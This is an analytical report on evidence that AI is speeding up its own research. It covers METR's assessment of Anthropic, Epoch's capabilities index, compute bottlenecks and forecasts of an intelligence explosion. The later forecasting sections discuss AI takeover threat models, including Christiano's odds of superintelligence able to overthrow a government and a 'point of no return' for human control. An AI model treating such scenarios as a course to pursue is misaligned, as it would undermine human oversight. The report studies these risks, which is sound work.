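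There is some evidence that AI systems run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. Cunningham and colleagues also report a test by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which AI systems tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors to the project estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. The AI systems found their first gains for much less, but they made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The AI results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what a better system would do. If the pattern holds, buying more copies of the same AI helps only for a while, and continued self-improvement depends on each generation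 being able to find improvements that the last could not.

### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of computing power. If the elasticity is 2, a laboratory responds by using about 20 percent more computing power per researcher. If it is 0, the laboratory keeps the same proportions, because every experiment needs a fixed amount of both. Above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they call them complements, and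 a fixed number of chips limits how much useful research effort is possible. A runaway would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a negative β).

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. Their first model treats all research computing power alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would be high enough to allow runaway progress. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so it counts how many near-full-size experiments a laboratory can run, and it gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is that low, more thinking would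 be almost useless without more experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second model because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it makes the number of full-size experiments constant. By contrast, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, puts final training runs at only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments at the other 90 percent. The two figures may define research differently, but they are far enough apart to show that outsiders know little about research computing power, the most important input here.

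The main disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Believers in a software intelligence explosion argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This doesn't hold if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best model's training run, because the company will use the better algorithms to train a better model on all its chips, and a near-full-size experiment will need as many chips as before. If researchers can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is still a one-off gain, and the ceiling on progress keeps rising only if AI systems keep getting better at learning from small experiments. That isn't far-fetched, because researchers already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones.

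A related objection is that past improvements in algorithms have mostly helped large training runs. If that continues, better algorithms would help little until companies had bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected bigger computers and wanted ways to use them. AI systems with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that help smaller training runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

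### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues use the growth equation to study the conditions for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. AI would not have to do all the research, but each improvement would have to add enough to research effort that the next one came sooner.

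Their calculation uses three quantities. The first is the return to research, the same r as before, which equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when progress is steady. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The second is how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and find that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point adds to research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for this.

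They therefore work out how large the third quantity would have to be to keep progress from slowing. With r at 1, research effort has to double whenever software efficiency doubles. A doubling in efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than 15 percent more productive, the loop would be strong enough to speed up progress.

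Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points comes to about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop has not been strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

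This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends heavily on the inputs. The effect could be much larger in the most recent of the 16 points than it is on average. The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they cite has it growing tenfold. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, and the loop would already be strong enough. But OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems rose a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

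Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, call the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop that falls short of the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent a point, it has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. If extra human effort improves the software by 1 percent, the better software eventually brings a further 0.6 percent, which brings another 0.36 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 percent. The loop amplifies people's work, though it could not keep accelerating without them. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI brings in, which a company can spend on more chips. This second loop is slower, because factories and data centres take years to build, but it makes an acceleration easier to sustain.

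Cunningham and colleagues also think acceleration is likely to come first in work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Progress in AI algorithms could speed up sharply without a similar change in medicine or the wider economy. A foundation would then face the transition at different times for different problems. The time left for alignment research could shrink to months while biology experiments still took as long as they do now.

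### How often technologies have jumped ahead

Another way to judge a claim about sudden progress in AI is to ask how common sudden progress has been in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at 38 historical trends for points where a technology leapt ahead of its past trend. The researchers measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, reaching 800 five years later would be a hundred years of progress in five, or a leap of 95 years.

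They found that 12 of the 38 trends had large, clear leaps, each worth at least a hundred years of earlier progress. Ten events caused these leaps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per unit of weight.

Twelve out of 38, or about a third, is too high a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain leaps. Many of the trends also covered centuries, and the chance of a large, clear leap in a given trend was about 0.1 percent per year. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no leap of even ten years, though two cases are too few to conclude much from. Leaps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures.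 Together, these findings suggest starting with a low estimate of the chance that AI's overall abilities will leap a century ahead in one step.

But a software intelligence explosion would not need such a leap, because AI could improve smoothly, with each doubling taking a little less time than the last. The closest historical parallel may be a change in the growth rate, such as the one after the invention of the printing press, when the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Grace, who led the research, counts a fairly sharp change of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends. But none of these technologies could do its own research, so the count is a poor guide to what would happen with AI that can.

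Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Grace notes that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years before 1919, but did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way, when years of improvement showed up at once. AI research could have a similar threshold if AI systems keep improving steadily but cannot replace a research team until they can do the last few tasks that still need a person.

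Leaps often came with a lasting change of pace. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a leap. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a funder who sees a sudden jump should not assume that the old pace will return.

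## Measurements of whether progress is speeding up

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, AI systems should be improving faster than they used to. AI ability has no natural unit, so researchers measure it indirectly, by the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, its score on a large collection of tests, or the share of a laboratory's work it does. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to data that outsiders don't normally see, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

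Progress is speeding up only if AI ability is doubling in less time than it used to. Large gains alone don't show this, because by most measures ability has grown roughly exponentially for years.

### Time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. The systems finish most of the short tasks and fail at most of the long ones. METR fits a curve to these results to estimate each system's 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is how long the task takes people, so a system with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

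METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. Later estimates show much faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's newer results, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 89 days for the period since 2024, or about seventeenfold growth a year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, gives roughly four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

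The results also depend on the required success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80 percent success rate, its horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The advance would therefore have been large only for people who could discard failed attempts.

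METR can no longer measure the best systems this way. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, it needs tasks that the system fails, and it has few that are long enough. Its upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was already more than 20 hours, which it attributed to noise from limited data. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because finding out how long each one takes means paying skilled people to work on it for weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

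An acceleration would be hard to detect with METR's current tasks. A system's horizon of 16 hours would grow to 128 hours in a year if it doubled every four months, or to 1,024 hours if it doubled every two months, and the tasks could not distinguish these two results.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids this problem by combining many tests. When AI systems begin to get nearly everything right on one test, the index relies on harder ones. Scores from systems that have taken both the old and new tests make it possible to put them on a single scale. On this scale, steady progress means gaining the same number of points every year.

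Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one clear speed-up in 2024 and a fairly constant pace since.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more formally on four measures of ability. Epoch fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which heads to infinity by a fixed date, as in the runaway version of the growth equation. A curve that can bend will usually fit past data better than one that can't, so Epoch compared how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

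Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models are an important advance, but they reflect a single change of method that people could have made without help from AI, so an acceleration in the index is only weak evidence for recursive self-improvement.

Epoch's index also covers only models that companies let outsiders test. If a laboratory uses a better model internally for months before releasing it, the index will be late in showing any speed-up that model causes. This delay matters more as laboratories come to rely on their own systems.

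### AI-written code and AI-led research

Laboratories can see how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

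These are large changes in how people work, but they do not show how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and AI saves 80 percent of that. The project then takes 76 percent as long as before, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking the code, and larger if faster coding let them try experiments they would otherwise have skipped.

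In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people answered with little effort. Individual productivity is also different from a company's rate of progress.

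In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's estimate from the spring, puts the speed-up in research engineering far below 12, at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later, before Anthropic announced its much stronger Mythos model. Even a true twelvefold gain in research effort would not make progress twelve times faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. In the growth equation, twelve times the effort doubles the pace of progress if λ is about 0.28. The polls and a twofold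 speed-up therefore do not strictly contradict each other, though reconciling them requires a severe penalty for duplication and waiting.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

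They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and figures for computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. They also conducted about 15 interviews and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

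The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before, which is about the smallest speedup that could count as a sharp transition.

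The result depends heavily on models that the public has not seen. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Without the newest internal models, the estimate was about 1.7, the figure Anthropic gave in the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

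METR's estimate also depends on its method, and different reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which would mean about 17 months of progress in a year instead of 23. The figure for Anthropic alone may be higher because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do, in which case the Anthropic figure may be the better guide.

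METR's overall judgment is therefore less precise than the measurement. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed. The judgment covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, and METR is less sure about broader and vaguer ones.

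METR's finding is more striking because its comparison period begins just before Epoch's index speeds up, so the old rate already reflects the arrival of reasoning models. If METR is right, Anthropic's later acceleration came on top of that. But METR also gives reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20 percent higher than METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.6 times.

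### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls the number substantially uncertain. It reached this estimate partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that the most obvious one, faster growth in training compute, did not happen. Anthropic's staff also described AI as a large help. But a company can speed up for other reasons, such as hiring better people or finding a better training method, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It thinks AI's contribution has grown since then.

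If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That would still be a large effect for a technology that, in early 2025, did not clearly make engineers more productive.

People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although there were signs that AI would soon make larger contributions on its own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

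METR also looked for the bottlenecks that sceptics of an intelligence explosion expect. It saw no evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data or computing power, for training or experiments, would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is some of the best evidence available on whether a fixed supply of chips would hold back a large number of AI researchers, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed and a serious shortage could still arise in 2028 even if there is none in the next year. METR itself is not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

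METR's estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates it studied had risen again recently, and the index has at times understated how much more useful models became in practice. The team had not expected much acceleration, because it thought diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power made a large speed-up unlikely unless other inputs grew remarkably fast.

### Anthropic's own estimates

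Anthropic's public statements before November sounded more modest. Its August risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

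According to Mowshowitz, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The estimates range from 1.5 to 1.9 partly because the higher figures include newer models. METR's best estimate is slightly below two, and that includes some speed-up that AI did not cause, so someone could accept all of METR's numbers and still deny that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research.

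Whether progress has doubled in speed matters because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling as a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more capable models, has a category for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this category has two conditions. Overall progress must be, or look likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the work rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

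Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it already has. Her case is reasonable if a speed-up of 1.9 times counts as "twice" and AI only has to be the main cause. A stricter reader could object that the speed-up due to AI is closer to 1.7 times, or that the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was higher than the average rate METR used. Funders have less need to settle this, since speed-ups of 1.9 and 2.1 times leave almost the same amount of time.

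### Hidden evidence and METR's independence

Nobody outside the two organisations can properly check the estimate. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on missing material, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence was also ambiguous, even to the researchers who saw it.

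McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a sensible worry if the details are as useful as he suggests. But because of the redactions, readers can't tell whether the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the index, as Mowshowitz believes METR is implying, or just a more complicated one. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

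METR's relationship with Anthropic is another possible source of doubt. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, but Anthropic and other laboratories give it access and free tokens. It used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse data. Access is probably a bigger problem than money, because an evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism, and Anthropic chose which information to share. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed.

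METR's record suggests that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. When it reviewed the company's February risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. In November, METR criticised the company's public risk report from August for understating the acceleration. This record makes deliberate flattery unlikely, but it does not replace an independent check of the data.

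### Messier work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the popular charts of AI progress are misleading. Researchers can grade a test automatically only if the task has a clear right answer, so tests tend to leave out the vague goals and incomplete information of ordinary work. Naam compares the charts with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the charts suggest.

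His main example is the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicted, and more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He says the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

This is good evidence against extending the time-horizon curve to tasks that would take a person months or years, but weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not published figures of the same quality as OpenAI's. Four months is also a short period. If staff choose to give better AI systems harder and vaguer work, success on tasks of a given length could stay flat while the systems improve. Checking whether that happened at OpenAI would require comparing the same kinds of task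 over time.

Naam and METR could both be right. METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and lists the index's bias toward tasks with checkable answers as a reason its estimate may be too high. Naam credits METR with trying to make its tests more realistic. If AI improves twice as fast on checkable tasks but more slowly on messy ones, AI research could speed up first in the parts that have clear scores, such as making a training run cheaper, while choosing which research to do might hardly speed up. This difference matters to funders of alignment because a large part of alignment research is working out what a good answer would look like.

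### OpenAI's pretraining measure

Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time and asked other laboratories to do the same. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. A drop from 10 to 8 means the model has become less uncertain about what comes next.

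Perplexity has some advantages over a set of test questions. It changes smoothly, and nobody has to write harder questions as models improve or decide which tasks are useful. OpenAI proposed using it to track how quickly the industry is progressing. Such tracking would be valuable if companies tried to slow down together, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged in September.

The measure leaves out everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason and use tools by rewarding it for success. An AI system can become much better at research while the model underneath predicts text about as well as before. A steady trend in perplexity would therefore be compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers the finished models. It would suggest that the acceleration came from later stages of training or was specific to Anthropic.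 Perplexity is comparable between laboratories only if they test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split it up.

### One speed-up or the start of a runaway

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year. Progress might have jumped to 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025 and stayed there, or it might have risen steadily from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate by October 2026. The table shows how many points a model would gain in each case if the old rate was 15 points a year.

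| Months after October 2025 | Old rate | One-off speed-up to 1.9 times | Rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 23 | 43 | 53 |
| 24 | 30 | 57 | 84 |

The two accelerations produce the same gain after a year. Halfway through that year they differ by only about three points, much less than the width of METR's confidence interval, which runs from about 23 to 42 points a year on the same assumption. By October 2027 the gap would be 27 points, which should be visible even in noisy data. But a rate that had risen for two years might still level off in the third.

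The rate of progress may not keep rising. Reasoning models made Epoch's index climb faster in 2024, and then the pace steadied. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar possibility, in which task lengths return to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, although METR's current tasks are too short to test this properly on the best systems.

The case for a continuing rise depends on what is causing the speed-up. A new training method gives a single boost, while AI that helps with research can give a larger boost each time it improves. METR believes AI now causes most of the acceleration and found no serious bottleneck, which makes a further rise more likely than it would be based on the index alone. Mowshowitz describes how several forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading the report. But the boost from AI can also run out if AI speeds up the easier parts of research and leaves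 the rest to people.

The next few generations of models should provide better evidence. If AI is causing a runaway, each generation should take less time than the last to add the same number of points, without a matching increase in staff or computing power. Laboratories will be able to see this months before anyone else because they use their models before releasing them. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace within weeks.

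## Forecasts of a sharp transition and what they assume

Five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, announced that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had asked a panel of experts when AGI would exist. Assuming it arrives this century, their median answer was 2050. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is moving, but they are also forecasting different events.

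### What the forecasters put dates on

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI system does all parts of AI research better than the best people. |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | An AI system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could do all white-collar work. |
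| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | AI is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. |
| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. |

The institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so a single profession that AI is slow to master could delay AGI by years. For example, a system could be better than anyone at AI research and still be a poor lawyer. The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which could take even longer.

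How far apart these milestones are depends on the strength of the feedback loop. In the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked Kokotajlo why he expected superintelligence so soon. Kokotajlo answered that once AI does all AI research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and today's remaining weaknesses, such as needing enormous amounts of data, will disappear fairly quickly. If he is right, the superhuman researcher and the superhuman lawyer will arrive within months of each other, but if the loop is weak, they could be a decade apart.

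Small differences in wording also change the forecast dates. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* points to a survey in which AI experts gave a 25 percent chance that AI could do all tasks better than a human by 2032, but expected the automation of all jobs to take much longer. The commenter suspects the experts hadn't thought very carefully about the questions, or expected people to keep preferring humans for some jobs.

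The point of no return is the hardest milestone to define. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, complaining that some people who talk like this mean human extinction, while others mean something milder, like a gradual loss of influence.

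### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project (2026) published its update quickly, on 10 November, "given the urgency of the topic". According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, all its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development by much. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

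These forecasts are less confident than the post's title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, suggests. On Patel's podcast later that month, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and added that it might take until 2028 or 2029. The other range starts at 35 percent, which would mean that AI probably won't be able to do all white-collar work by the start of 2028.

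The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. It mattered so much because it contradicted an assumption they had made a year earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model had, in significant part because they expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR then estimated that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that followed at roughly 4 percent.

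A simplified calculation, not the group's own model, shows how much this can matter. It assumes that in November 2026 a superhuman AI researcher was either four or eight years away at the old pace of progress. The table gives the number of months it would take to reach one at different speeds.

| Pace of progress | Four years of work left | Eight years of work left |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 1.2 times the old pace | 40 | 80 |
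| Steady at 1.9 times the old pace | 25 | 51 |
| 1.9 times at first, doubling every year | 16 | 24 |
| 1.9 times at first, doubling every six months | 12 | 17 |

With four years of work left, raising the assumed pace from 1.2 to METR's 1.9 moves the date from early 2030 to late 2028. A 2027 date also requires assuming that the pace will keep rising steeply. METR's data can't confirm this yet, because a one-off speed-up fits them about as well. If the pace does keep rising steeply, the amount of work left has little effect on the date. Doubling it adds only five months (bottom row), compared with more than two years if the pace stays at 1.9.

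The AI Futures forecasters consider research taste the main reason AI companies still need human researchers, and they discuss AI's lack of it as one thing that could stop the rise. For a superhuman AI researcher to exist in 2027, AI would have to acquire research taste, or do without it, within about a year.

Mother Jones reports that OpenAI later published richer data on its own progress than METR could publish about Anthropic. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving. This makes it less likely that METR's finding holds for the whole industry. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in 2027, because one company would be enough to start it.

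### Christiano's odds and Mowshowitz's

Paul Christiano, who expects an intelligence explosion but a continuous takeoff, also gave a near-term forecast in November, speaking as a private citizen. He thinks that on the current path, with nobody slowing down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to be head of AI safety at a US government agency.

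In a lecture in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "material risk even within the next six to 18 months" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). These claims differ from the one in three, because a system able to overthrow a government might never try, or people might stop it. In the introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a third estimate, about a 50% chance of a takeover if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate has no date, so a funder can't use it to set a deadline.

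Christiano bases his argument for speed partly on AI's recent progress in mathematics. He told the Toronto audience that AI had produced a surge of results in October that surpassed the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning saw a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but AI companies also put far more money and attention into automating it. The comparison makes a jump in AI research more plausible than it was a year ago. But it doesn't show that the jump will come in 2027, because proofs are much quicker to check than ideas about training large models.

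In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz remarks that Christiano might have described a similar future in 2016, apart from the timing. The new evidence has changed Christiano's timeline more than his view of what will happen.

Mowshowitz is a little more cautious about the dates. He puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if companies pressed ahead and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, but considers this unlikely. He also thinks many forecasters overreacted to METR's report, partly because they had ignored months of similar statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. He gives the example of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times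 this year.

A funder should therefore be careful about relying on how many forecasters agree. Several respected people brought their dates forward in the same month, but they were mostly reacting to one report, whose best evidence was not public. They also know each other well. Mother Jones notes that Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra are married. It also notes that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most still think a timeline of a few years is more likely than one of a few months.

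### The September paper

Before METR's report came out, a broader group made a vaguer forecast in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy.

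Chan and colleagues don't give a probability of an intelligence explosion by any particular year. The closest they come is noting that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such an AI would fall short of a superhuman researcher, since someone might still have to choose the projects and judge the results.

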